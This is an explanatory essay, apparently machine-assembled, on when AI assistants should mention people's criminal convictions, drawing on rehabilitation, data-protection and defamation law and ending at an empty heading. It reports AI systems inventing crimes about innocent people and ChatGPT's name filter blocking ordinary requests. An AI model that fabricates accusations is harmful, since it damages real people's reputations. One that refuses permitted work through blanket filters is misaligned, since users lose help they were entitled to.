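A flattering text can deceive readers even if every sentence in it is true. The HuffPost and Forbes articles about Epstein misled readers by leaving out his sex offences, and an assistant that helps everyone equally might have written them. Critics of the content-based position regard this as its central failure, because the assistant would be helping the user in a way that harms readers.

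OpenAI's Model Spec gives this complaint some support. Its default against misleading people protects third parties as well as users, and it covers lies of omission, which OpenAI defines as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A user who asks for a tribute usually knows about the conviction already, but the tribute's readers may not.

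Whether an assistant should mention a conviction or legal finding depends largely on the genre. People don't expect a campaign speech to list the candidate's worst moments or a birthday poem to mention a fraud trial. OpenAI similarly lets its model invent government statistics for a spoof news story, reasoning that the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. But a contributor article in Forbes looks like journalism, so readers expect it to mention its subject's sex offence, as they would expect of an encyclopedia entry or an investment firm's "About" page. The assistant should include the finding in texts like these.

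Another partial remedy is for the assistant to write the poem as asked and add a note outside it, such as "This leaves out his 2021 conviction for racketeering and sex trafficking, which you may want to mention if you publish it." An honest user who had forgotten the conviction, or never knew about it, can then decide whether to mention it. A dishonest user will delete the note, leaving readers no better off. If the assistant added such a note to every joke and birthday verse, users would also find it preachy and learn to skip it.

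A user may ask for a profile that looks impartial but insist that it omit the conviction. The Model Spec appears to allow this, because an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, though OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. A developer that takes the content-based position seriously should go further and have the assistant refuse to write the profile without the finding, while offering to write an openly labeled tribute instead. This refusal would still be content-based, because the reason for it is the false impression the profile would give. For the same reason, the assistant should refuse to write an impartial-looking drug review that hides a failed trial.

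Supporters have to concede that an assistant will often write a polished letter to investors for a convicted fraudster if the letter contains no false statements, and that a rule based on who is asking might have stopped him.

### A relevance test for unprompted mention

An assistant also needs a way to decide when to mention a finding that nobody asked about. A biography of R. Kelly should include his convictions, but an answer about Trump's height doesn't need to mention that he was convicted.

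American securities law offers a useful model. Public companies must disclose their directors' and executive officers' criminal convictions from the past ten years, excluding traffic violations and other minor offences, if the convictions are material to judging the person's ability or integrity. The rule ties disclosure to the reader's decision, which here is whether to trust these people with money.

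An assistant could decide whether to mention a finding by asking whether a reasonable reader who learned of it later would feel misled about what they were reading to learn. A summary of Trump's trade policy can omit his conviction, but an account of how he ran his businesses should include it. A list of R. Kelly's chart positions can leave out his crimes, but an overview of his life can't, because his trials and imprisonment are a large part of it. A three-sentence biography of Trump should probably mention the verdict, since he is the only American president convicted of a felony. When a finding is relevant, the assistant should state the offence and the finding's current status in a sentence or less, then return to the subject.

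The assistant should apply the same threshold to facts that help the person. If a biography mentions that prosecutors charged a politician but omits that the jury acquitted her, a reader who later learned of the acquittal would feel just as misled. The assistant should also apply the threshold to people without convictions, so it mentions a rival's civil settlement or regulatory fine under the same conditions.

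The test still leaves the developer some discretion. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a drink-driving conviction belongs in a short profile of a transport minister, and their politics may affect their answers. But a mistake here leaves the profile with one sentence too many or too few, which the user can fix by asking, whereas a mistaken refusal leaves the user with no profile at all. The decision is also harder when the conviction is old. If the minister committed the offence at nineteen and is now sixty, the conviction may be of little use to a reader, and some countries' laws would treat it as spent.

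## The case for leaving some convictions out

The relevance test is based only on the reader's interest. Supporters of leaving some convictions out also want to consider the interest of the person with the record. They argue that an assistant should not bring up a conviction if the person served the sentence decades ago and the reader is mildly curious about it but doesn't need to know.

An assistant might leave out some convictions for two reasons, which lead to different rules. One is fairness to people who have served their sentence, which would cover even a retired singer who has never heard of the company behind the assistant. The other is the developer's wish to avoid legal trouble, which mostly benefits people who complain.

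### Rehabilitation in Britain and Germany

Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 excuses people from telling employers about a spent conviction, and section 4 treats them "for all purposes in law" as people who never committed the offence. Warby (2018), in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*, a High Court judgment on two businessmen with spent convictions, explains that the time before a conviction becomes spent depends partly on the offender's age, but not on the kind of offence.

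Parliament has more than once extended the range of prison sentences that can become spent in England and Wales. Until March 2014, a sentence of more than 30 months could never become spent, and the limit then rose to 48 months. The Disclosure & Barring Service's *Changes to the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act* (2025) explains that since October 2023, sentences of more than one year and up to four years become spent four years after they end. Sentences of more than four years for serious violent, sexual or terrorist offences still never become spent. A conviction can therefore become spent because the law changed, long after newspapers reported it.

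The Act does not stop anyone, including an AI assistant, from publishing a spent conviction. Under section 8, a newspaper that accurately reports one can still defend itself against a defamation claim unless the claimant proves malice. Supporters of leaving some convictions out rely on the policy behind section 4, that the public has an interest in letting offenders start again.

German courts have applied a similar policy to the media. In January 1969 two men killed four sleeping soldiers at an ammunition depot in Lebach. A friend who had helped to plan the raid but stayed away from it received six years as an accessory. The broadcaster ZDF planned to show, shortly before his likely release, a docudrama that used his name and photograph. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 June 1973* (1973) barred ZDF from showing it in that form while his case continued.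 The judges accepted that the public's interest usually comes first while a serious crime is news, but held that broadcasters may not identify an offender in later coverage if doing so could endanger his return to society.

The ruling has limits. The two main offenders later tried to stop another film about the murders, but the same court let the broadcaster show it in 1999, as Schnur (2000) reports in *Constitutional Court Overturns Court Bans on Film Broadcast*. Thirty years had passed, and only people who already knew the men could have recognised them. The court held that having served a sentence does not give someone a general right to keep the media from raising the crime.

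Online archives made the problem harder because they keep old articles easy to find. A man who had shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981 left prison in 2002. By then the magazine Der Spiegel had put three articles naming him online, and they were among the top results for his name. He accepted that the case was part of history but denied that the public still needed to know who he was. In *Domestic fundamental rights remain the primary standard of review* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court sent his claim back because the lower court had not considered whether the magazine could shield the articles from searches for his name while leaving them otherwise available. The court also said that people may not decide alone what others should forget about them.

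This case was a double murder, so the seriousness of a crime does not decide the matter by itself in Germany. The decision also distinguishes the history of a crime from the profile of a person. An assistant could follow it by describing the yacht murders to a user who asks about them, but not necessarily mentioning them to a user who enters the man's name to learn about his later work.

### Search engines and convictions

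The idea that a name search needs its own rule comes from *Google Spain* (2014), a case about debt rather than crime. A Spanish lawyer objected that a search for his name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google could be required to remove such links from searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the page lawfully and kept it online. The person doesn't have to prove harm. The court said that the person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page through a name search, unless there is a particular reason to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life. By October 2017, people had asked Google to remove almost 1.9 million links, according to Warby.

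Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets stricter rules for data about criminal convictions. An organisation may process this data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Other articles allow for free expression, and member states must provide exemptions where needed for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work.

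The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how this applies to a search engine in *Case C-136/17* (2019), usually called *GC and Others v CNIL*. Four people had asked Google to remove links and failed to persuade the French data protection authority to intervene. One was a politician who wanted to remove links to articles about an investigation into party funding. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) notes that the articles did not give the outcome. Another had been sentenced for sexually assaulting minors.

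The Court of Justice of the European Union held that reports of an investigation or trial count as data about offences even if nobody ever showed that the person committed one. Once someone asks for a link to be removed, the search engine may keep it only if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. The court's press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), adds that if the link stays but old reports no longer match the person's legal situation, the search engine must rearrange the results so that the overall picture is current, with pages about the present position first.

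That last duty applies well to an assistant. If a model's sources include 40 articles about a politician's arrest and one about the acquittal, its answer will tend to dwell on the arrest. Under the court's approach, the answer would begin with the acquittal. This corrects outdated information, and it usually requires the assistant to add information rather than omit it.

None of these rulings concerned an AI assistant. An assistant resembles a search engine when a user types a name and receives a profile, but it also writes the profile, as a newspaper does. Its developer probably could not rely on the exemption for journalism. Google tried to use the British version in 2018, and the judge rejected the argument because journalism was not Google's only purpose in processing the data, if it was a purpose at all.

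### Two businessmen and a doctor

In a 2018 case, two people with spent convictions got opposite results. The court called them NT1 and NT2 to avoid publicising the convictions they wanted forgotten. Both had become businessmen with only a limited role in public life.

NT1 was sentenced to four years in prison in the late 1990s for conspiracy to account falsely. He denied his guilt at trial, and Warby thought he still did. He had also published blog and social media posts that misrepresented his business history and vouched for his integrity, partly to push reports of his conviction down the search results. He still handled large sums of money. Warby concluded that people dealing with him still had a use for the information, and left the links in place.

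According to the official summary of *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (High Court of Justice, 2018), Google had to remove the links about NT2's conviction from searches for his name, but the pages could stay online and appear in other searches. NT2 had authorised an investigations firm to tap phones and hack computers to find out who was behind a hostile campaign, including death threats, against his company. He pleaded guilty, was sentenced to six months and served about six weeks. The judge believed his remorse, found no sign that he would do it again and noted that he now worked in a different field and had young children.

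The judge held that a spent conviction normally weighs heavily against further disclosure, but not automatically, because the court must still weigh it against what other people have reason to know. NT1's posts advertising his honesty made his past dishonesty relevant again. For the same reason, an assistant that would leave an old fraud out of a short profile should include it in an article praising the same person's integrity in business.

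The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), which concerned a newspaper's own archive. A doctor had caused a fatal road accident in 1994. He served his sentence and obtained formal rehabilitation (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Belgium*, 2023), but in 2008 the daily Le Soir added an article with his full name to its online archive. Belgian courts ordered the paper to replace the name with an X. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber) : Hurbain v. Belgium*, reports that the judges upheld the order by 12 votes to five, the first time they had allowed a change to a lawfully published article in a news archive. The doctor was not well known, the article no longer had any topical or historical interest, and its availability had given him a "virtual criminal record".

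The five dissenters thought that removing the article from search results would have been enough. Their objection to altering the archive would not apply to an assistant, because omitting a conviction from a reply leaves the archive unchanged. But if most people come to ask an assistant instead of looking things up, its omissions will have much the same effect as removing the search result.

### The American contrast

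American publishers rarely have to weigh any of this. In *Cox Broadcasting v Cohn* (1975), a father sued a Georgia television station for naming his daughter, who had died after a rape. A reporter had found her name in the indictments. The Supreme Court held that the state could not make the station pay for accurately broadcasting information from open court records. Those records normally include convictions too, even old ones.

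California's Supreme Court had taken a more European view in *Briscoe v Reader's Digest* (1971), when it let a man sue a magazine for naming him in an account of a hijacking he had committed years earlier. An editor's note to an English version of the Lebach ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 35, 202* (1973), calls *Briscoe* almost the exact equivalent of that ruling. In 2004 the California court held that, because of *Cox*, *Briscoe* no longer applied where the facts came from public court records.

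An American developer therefore has little legal reason to omit an accurate conviction at home, though it may still think omission fair. The same developer may face a complaint if its assistant mentions the conviction to European users. It could vary answers by country, so that the assistant mentions a singer's conviction to users in Chicago but not in Paris. Google already varies links by country, and the EU court ruled in a separate case, on the same day as *GC*, that Google does not have to remove links worldwide.

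### A minister and a retired singer

The European courts weigh much the same things: the time since the offence, its gravity, the person's role in public life, their conduct since (including remorse), and whether the information is still relevant to anyone's decisions. Suppose an English court sentenced two people to 18 months for tax evasion 20 years ago. Both have apologised, and both convictions are spent. One is now finance minister, and the other is a singer who had some hits in the 1980s and retired 30 years ago.

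The minister and the singer are alike in time elapsed, gravity and remorse, and differ only in public role and continuing relevance. The minister's conviction bears on a decision voters will make, because the minister sets the taxes other people must pay and voters can remove the government. The only decision people have to make about the singer is whether to listen to the records.

| Request | Finance minister | Retired singer |
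|---|---|---|
| Short biography | Mention the conviction, its date and the apology | Leave it out |
| Full account of the person's life | Include it | Include it briefly if it shaped the career, otherwise leave it out |
| Poem of praise | Leave it out unless the user wants it | Leave it out unless the user wants it |
| Satirical sketch | Use it freely | Use it if the user raises it |
| "Does this person have a conviction?" | Answer, with the date | Answer, with the date and the fact that it is spent |

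The answers in the table depend on the facts. If the singer had been sentenced to ten years in prison for abusing children, the conviction would never become spent and a short biography should mention it. The transport minister's drink-driving at nineteen can stay out of a three-sentence profile, but it probably belongs in a longer one. If the singer came out of retirement to run a charity's finances, the case would be closer to NT1's than to NT2's.

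The weak point is the last row, where a landlord can ask about the singer's record and get an answer. Leaving the conviction out therefore hides it only from people who were not looking for it. Supporters can reply that removing a search link has the same limit, since it makes a conviction harder to find without making it secret. A developer that wants to go further could have the assistant decline background checks on people with no current public role, but should not have it falsely deny a conviction.

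The factors are also hard to apply. Warby decided the two claims after seven days of hearings in which lawyers cross-examined both men, and he found the matter "more finely balanced" than either side did. An assistant has only a few old news reports, which may give the sentence but not the date of release. It can usually estimate how much time has passed and the person's present role. It has almost no way to judge remorse, and a publicist can write a statement of remorse on request, so a developer should give that factor little weight. Search engines assess links one at a time, after someone asks, so a developer could use cautious general defaults and leave the difficult cases to a human reviewer.

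### The names ChatGPT would not write

Legal caution is different because the developer is weighing its own risk. Someone whose conviction an assistant mentions may sue or complain to a regulator, but a user will probably never notice that a biography left something out. So a company that cares only about avoiding legal claims will leave out too much.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would stop with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". 404 Media found that two law professors' names had the same effect. Willison (2024) listed six such names and pointed out that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The models themselves could therefore produce the names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the block to a hard-coded filter that reacted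 to the names in any context.

| Name | Who he was | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Complained that ChatGPT had invented a prison sentence for him |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim against him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown |
| David Faber | Presenter at the business channel CNBC | Unknown |
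| Guido Scorza | Member of Italy's data protection authority | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Unclear, as many people have this name | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggested that the last of these was a theatre historian who had been mistaken for a Chechen member of Islamic State on terrorist watch lists. According to a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name for privacy protection. The company removed the block within days. A spokesman, Metin Parlak, said ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", but OpenAI would not discuss the historian or other individual cases.

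The blocks protected people poorly. Other people named David Mayer couldn't use their own name in ChatGPT, and neither could anyone who wanted help writing to them. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that the app had returned an error for searches of his name for more than a year. TechSpot reported that he had never threatened to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him. None of the known reasons for the blocks involved a true conviction. The filter was the crudest form of person-based rule, and it ignored the time passed, the gravity of the offence and the person's public role, all of which a court might weigh.

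It is unclear whether the other five blocks are still in place in December 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported in April 2025 that Turley was still complaining of suppression. But the report is weak evidence of what ChatGPT did by then, because the names it gave included David Mayer, which ChatGPT had been able to write since December 2024.

### Silence and a clean record

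A biography that omits a conviction without notice looks the same as the biography of someone who never had one, whereas an error message would at least alert the user to a problem. The user cannot tell whether the person has a clean record, the assistant never learned of a conviction, or the developer decided to leave it out. Someone who relies on the profile to choose a business partner may wrongly assume that the person has no convictions.

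A visible block can itself damage a person's reputation. A user who sees ChatGPT fail at a mayor's name may suspect a scandal, though the name was blocked because the scandal was false. A note such as "I have left out some legal information about this person" would do similar damage if it appeared only on the profiles of people with a record, because it would reveal that they had one.

A developer can avoid this by attaching the same sentence to every profile of someone with no current public role: "Profiles like this one may omit old or minor legal findings, so do not use them as a background check." Since people with clean records would get it too, the sentence would not reveal who has a finding against them. The developer should also publish the categories of findings that its assistant omits and report how many individual requests it has granted, without naming anyone. Users would still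 not learn whether the retired singer has a conviction, but they would know that the profile is not evidence that the singer has none.

### Would politicians gain most?

Politicians have more to gain than most people from having their records left out, and more money for lawyers. One of the four claimants in *GC* was a politician who wanted a party-funding investigation removed from his search results. If assistants leave out information in response to complaints, the most effective complaints will come from powerful people.

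This is a good objection to legal caution, since a company trying to avoid lawsuits has most reason to fear a rich claimant. It is much weaker against the fairness argument, because all the European tests count a role in public life in favour of disclosure. A serving minister would get little protection from them, and Trump would get none. An assistant that accepted the fairness argument would therefore treat his New York conviction the same way as an assistant that helps everyone equally.

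An assistant's reply depends on how its developer defines a public role. The definition should cover anyone who holds or seeks public office or controls public money. Fame is a bad measure because a town council candidate may be unknown outside one ward, but voters there still need to know about a conviction for stealing from a local club. Millions of people may remember a singer who no longer has power over anyone.

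A harder problem is that someone in an old report may later become a public figure. The free-expression group Article 19 and 15 others warned of this in *Hurbain*, according to the European Court of Human Rights. A businessman could have his fraud conviction removed from search results at 45 and run for parliament at 50. An assistant can respond to this better than an altered archive can, because it can stop omitting the conviction as soon as he declares his candidacy. This depends on the assistant checking for a current role before it writes, and on the original reports still being available.

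## What defamation law allows an assistant to say about crimes

Defamation is a statement to other people that wrongly damages someone's reputation, and a false accusation of crime is the standard example. A conviction usually protects whoever mentions it, because a court has already found the accusation proven, so an assistant need not avoid all mention of people's crimes. Publishers face legal trouble when they misstate a conviction or attach it to the wrong person, and AI assistants have made both mistakes.

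### Truth and fault in American law

In the United States, a public figure who sues over a statement has to prove that it was false, and small errors don't count. Under the substantial truth rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a statement is false only if it would affect the reader differently from the truth. An assistant that says Trump was convicted of 36 felonies instead of 34 has not defamed him, because nobody would think worse of him for the extra two. Saying he was "convicted of bribery" would be false under this rule. "Convicted of election fraud" is less clear, because his felony charges depended on an election offence. Since a statement can be wrong but lawful, a developer should not use defamation law as its standard of accuracy.

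Public figures must also prove "actual malice", a requirement that the Supreme Court created in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). They have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite is not part of the test. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

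The Supreme Court applied this standard to a case of mistaken identity in *Ocala Star-Banner v. Damron* (1971). A Florida newspaper had reported that Leonard Damron, a mayor running for county tax assessor, faced a perjury charge. The real defendant was his brother James, but an editor who had never heard of James had changed the name. A jury awarded Leonard $22,000, but the Court threw out the award because he had not had to prove actual malice. On the same day, in *Monitor Patriot v. Roy*, it held that an accusation of crime is always relevant to a candidate's fitness for office, however old the crime. An American assistant can therefore discuss politicians' records freely, and a politician whom it confuses with a criminal relative has little remedy.

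A conviction does not by itself make someone a public figure. Ilya Wolston pleaded guilty to contempt in the 1950s after failing to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spying. A book published in 1974 listed him as a Soviet agent. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the Supreme Court held that he was a private individual, so he did not have to prove actual malice. Many people with a minor record are also private individuals, and an assistant has to take more care with claims about them than with claims about a senator.

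American states also protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, even if an allegation made in court turns out to be false. Under this fair report privilege, a publisher can safely write that prosecutors accused a banker of theft. In some states the reader must be able to tell that the information comes from an official proceeding, so "prosecutors alleged that she stole the money" is safer than "she stole the money".

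The privilege does not cover a report that gets the court's decision wrong. *Time* magazine reported that a court had granted the tyre heir Russell Firestone a divorce partly because of his wife's adultery. The judge's decision was confusing, but the Florida courts held that it contained no finding of adultery. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to give inaccurate reports of judgments special constitutional protection, but it sent the case back to decide whether the magazine had been at fault.

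Some American courts also hold that a person's reputation can be so bad that another false statement cannot harm it. In *Cardillo v. Doubleday* (1975), a federal appeals court applied this "libel-proof plaintiff" doctrine to a man serving 21 years in prison who had sued over a book about the Mafia. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, rejected the doctrine in 1984, writing that Benedict Arnold was a traitor, "but he was not a shoplifter to boot". Courts that accept the doctrine often limit it to accusations that resemble the person's known crimes. A developer could not rely on it if an assistant invented a murder conviction for R. Kelly.

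### "Liable for rape"

E. Jean Carroll's civil case against Donald Trump shows how much can depend on the wording of a finding. Carroll said that Trump had raped her in a New York department store in the 1990s, which he denies. In May 2023 a federal jury considered rape and sexual abuse as separate questions and found that she had proved sexual abuse but not rape. It also found that he had defamed her by calling her account a hoax, and awarded her $5 million in all.

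Judge Lewis Kaplan had told the jury to use the definition of rape then in New York's criminal code, which required penetration by a penis. In July 2023 he rejected Trump's argument that the damages were too high for mere groping. Kaplan wrote that the jury had implicitly found that Trump forcibly penetrated Carroll with his fingers, and that many people would call this rape in ordinary speech. New York has since widened its legal definition.

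Trump also sued Carroll for telling CNN "Oh yes he did" after the jury found she had not proved rape. Kaplan dismissed that claim in August 2023, ruling that her words were substantially true.

On 10 March 2024 the ABC News presenter George Stephanopoulos said repeatedly on air that juries had found Trump "liable for rape". Trump sued in Florida. ABC cited Kaplan's rulings in asking the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Cecilia Altonaga refused in July 2024. Carroll had been describing what Trump did to her, whereas Stephanopoulos was describing what a jury decided, so Altonaga reasoned that the legal definition the jury had used mattered more than the public's use of the word. A reasonable viewer could conclude that the jury had found that Trump raped Carroll, when it had answered no to that question.

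ABC settled in December 2024, one day after a magistrate judge ordered Trump and Stephanopoulos to give sworn evidence. It agreed to pay $15 million towards a presidential foundation and museum and $1 million towards Trump's legal fees, and it published a note of regret. The network gave no detailed reason. It had a respectable defence, since Trump would have had to prove actual malice and a federal judge had written that the jury found what most people would call rape. But it had already failed to end the case early, and it faced sworn questioning and a trial against a man about to become president. Because ABC settled, no court decided whether the broadcast was defamatory.

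An assistant can avoid the problem by stating the verdict and the judge's comment separately: "In 2023 a New York civil jury found that Trump had sexually abused and defamed E. Jean Carroll. It did not find that he had raped her under the state's legal definition at the time, though the judge later wrote that its finding amounted to rape in the ordinary sense of the word." This is longer than "liable for rape," but neither side could fairly object to it. A short answer can use only the first sentence.

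### England, Germany and Australia

English law is harder on publishers because section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013 makes them prove that what they wrote was substantially true, and public figures do not have to show actual malice. But section 1 requires every claimant to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Someone with a long record of theft may struggle to show this if an assistant wrongly adds one more theft. The requirement therefore protects publishers in some of the same cases as the American libel-proof doctrine, but a judge looks at the statement's actual effect instead of assuming in advance that the person has no reputation left to harm.

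Under section 13 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968, if a person suing for defamation in England stands convicted of an offence, the conviction is conclusive evidence that they committed it. This makes the publisher's task much easier, because the claimant cannot use the libel case to retry the criminal one. Before the Act, a conviction did not count as evidence of guilt in an English civil case. Alfie Hinds, whom a jury had convicted of robbing a furniture store, sued a retired detective for writing that he was guilty, and in 1964 a libel jury awarded him £1,300. Parliament responded with section 13.

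Section 13 stops applying once an appeal court quashes the conviction, and it covers only convictions by courts in the United Kingdom and British military courts. An English publisher could easily prove that a New York jury convicted Trump, but would need the invoices, the ledgers and the witnesses to prove that he falsified business records. "A New York jury convicted him of falsifying business records" is therefore safer to publish in England than "he falsified business records". English law also gives some protection to fair and accurate reports of public court proceedings anywhere in the world.

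In England, malice can defeat the truth defence if the conviction is spent. English judges have taken malice to mean an irrelevant, spiteful or improper motive, unlike American actual malice, which concerns what the publisher knew. If a user asks an assistant about a neighbour's spent theft conviction and posts the answer to humiliate the neighbour, the user could be liable even though the post is true. Proving malice against the developer would be much harder, because its staff have probably never heard of the neighbour.

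In Germany, section 186 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to assert a degrading fact about someone unless the fact is demonstrably true. Under section 190, a final conviction proves that the person committed the offence, and a final acquittal before the statement was made rules out any proof that they did. A conviction under appeal does not yet count as proof. If O. J. Simpson had been finally acquitted in Germany and then lost a civil case there, a newspaper could report both results but could not defend calling him a murderer by proving that he was one. Under section 192, even a true statement can be a criminal insult because of its form or circumstances, so an assistant writing satire about a German convict should mock the deed rather than just abuse the person.

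Australian defamation law resembles England's, but its uniform legislation explicitly covers convictions by foreign courts. An Australian conviction is conclusive evidence of guilt, while a foreign conviction is evidence that the claimant may try to rebut. Claimants in most of the country have had to show serious harm since 2021.

| | United States | England and Wales | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
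| Who must prove the point? | A public figure must prove that the statement was false | The publisher must prove that it was true | The publisher must prove that it was true | The publisher must prove that it was true |
| What does a conviction prove? | It often stops the person from denying guilt in a later civil case | Guilt, conclusively, if a UK court convicted the claimant and the conviction stands | Guilt, once the conviction is final | Guilt, conclusively, if an Australian court convicted the claimant |
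| What about an acquittal? | The publisher may still argue that the person did it | The publisher may still try to prove that the person did it | An earlier final acquittal rules out proof of guilt | The publisher may still try to prove that the person did it |
| Extra hurdle for the claimant | Actual malice, if a public figure | Serious harm | None comparable | Serious harm in most of the country |
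| Can a true old conviction cause liability? | Rarely | Yes, if it is spent and the publisher acted with malice | Yes, mainly under privacy and personality rights | Rarely in defamation, though separate laws restrict some uses |

### Other people's crimes

These rules developed around newspapers, but American AI developers can't rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to avoid them. The section protects online services from liability for what other people post, and an assistant writes its own sentences. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why it doesn't apply in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

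Many of the reported errors attribute a real crime to the wrong person. Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace consultant who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who went to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. The summary described the consultant's career and then the other man's 18-year sentence as if the two men were the same person. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the case produced no public ruling on whether Microsoft had defamed him.

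The same thing can happen to a company. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it wants at least $110 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a key deadline, according to Volokh's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of his Reason posts on these lawsuits. The federal judge returned the case to state court.

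In other cases the assistant identified the right person but got his role wrong. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whose name ChatGPT later refused to write, had helped expose a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT said he was among those imprisoned for it. Hood threatened to sue in 2023 but did not. James Keene, an American author, has a drug conviction. In prison he helped the FBI by befriending Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and Apple TV made a drama series about it. According to Keene's complaint, Google's AI Overviews claimed in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In June 2026 an Overview said he was in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is serving life.

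Keene's case also tests how far a real conviction can excuse false claims about a person's record. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes more recent Overviews that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and said he received a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons offence and was no kingpin. Google might defend some of these claims as exaggerations of his actual record, but it could hardly defend the claim of three murders that way. In a long profile, a reader might recognize the life sentence as false and still believe the weapons charge, because it fits the rest of his story.

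Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which made the rest easier to believe. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relied on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, not on defamation law, so Holmen did not need to show that anyone else had read the answer. OpenAI replied that the error came from an older version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. The newer version stopped producing the claim, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

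A man in Utah makes a similar claim in *Murray v. Alphabet*, a suit against Google's parent company over an AI Overview that allegedly accused him of sex crimes. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* reports that he says the accusations appear nowhere else. Most of the American suits are of this kind, but Volokh counts two newer ones in which the claimants say the AI mischaracterised real events. Those are closer to the mistake an assistant is likely to make about a convicted politician, which is to describe a real conviction slightly wrongly.

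### Is a warning enough?

Developers usually put a notice near an answer saying that AI can make mistakes. Such notices helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

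Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ended the case in OpenAI's favour on 19 May 2025 for three reasons. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), she first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew about ChatGPT's weaknesses, had seen several warnings and worked out that the claim was false before he used it. She also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he had no damages to recover.

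Each reason would have been enough on its own, so the ruling does not establish that a warning always protects a developer. Riehl was also an unusually careful reader. Inforrm, a British media law blog, points out that as people trust AI more, it will be harder to argue that they do not take its answers as fact. An English claimant in Walters's position might struggle for a different reason, because an accusation is unlikely to cause serious harm when its only reader disbelieves it. Inforrm adds that English courts have yet to decide who counts as the publisher of an AI's statement.

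The ruling on fault could prove more valuable to developers. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a product it knew would sometimes invent things. Cason disagreed, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the opinion as implying that a developer that takes steps against invented answers cannot have acted with actual malice. That is too broad as a general rule, because a company could work hard on accuracy overall and still ignore a specific falsehood that someone had reported to it.

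Google made the argument about warnings in Keene's case, telling the federal court in Chicago in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September, noting that the parties disagreed about whether any disclaimer had appeared. The argument is also commercially awkward for Google, which puts the Overviews at the top of the page so that people will use them to learn facts.

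The Munich regional court held on 28 May 2026 that an AI Overview was Google's own statement and not a list of search results, so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines and hosts (LG München I, 2026). A Munich publisher had complained about the Overview, which appeared when users searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview answered yes and described subscription traps and fake phone calls. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated firms, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

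Google had told the Munich judges that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a statement makes sense by itself, the publisher is responsible for it even if further reading would correct it. They added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected a few of the publisher's requests and made Google pay 80 per cent of the court costs. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

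A Hamburg court had reached a similar result in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, had falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact, and the court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Neither German case concerned a conviction, but the reasoning would apply to a statement about one. A developer that treats its assistant's answers as only suggestions therefore has some legal support in Georgia but very little in Germany.

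### What changes after a complaint

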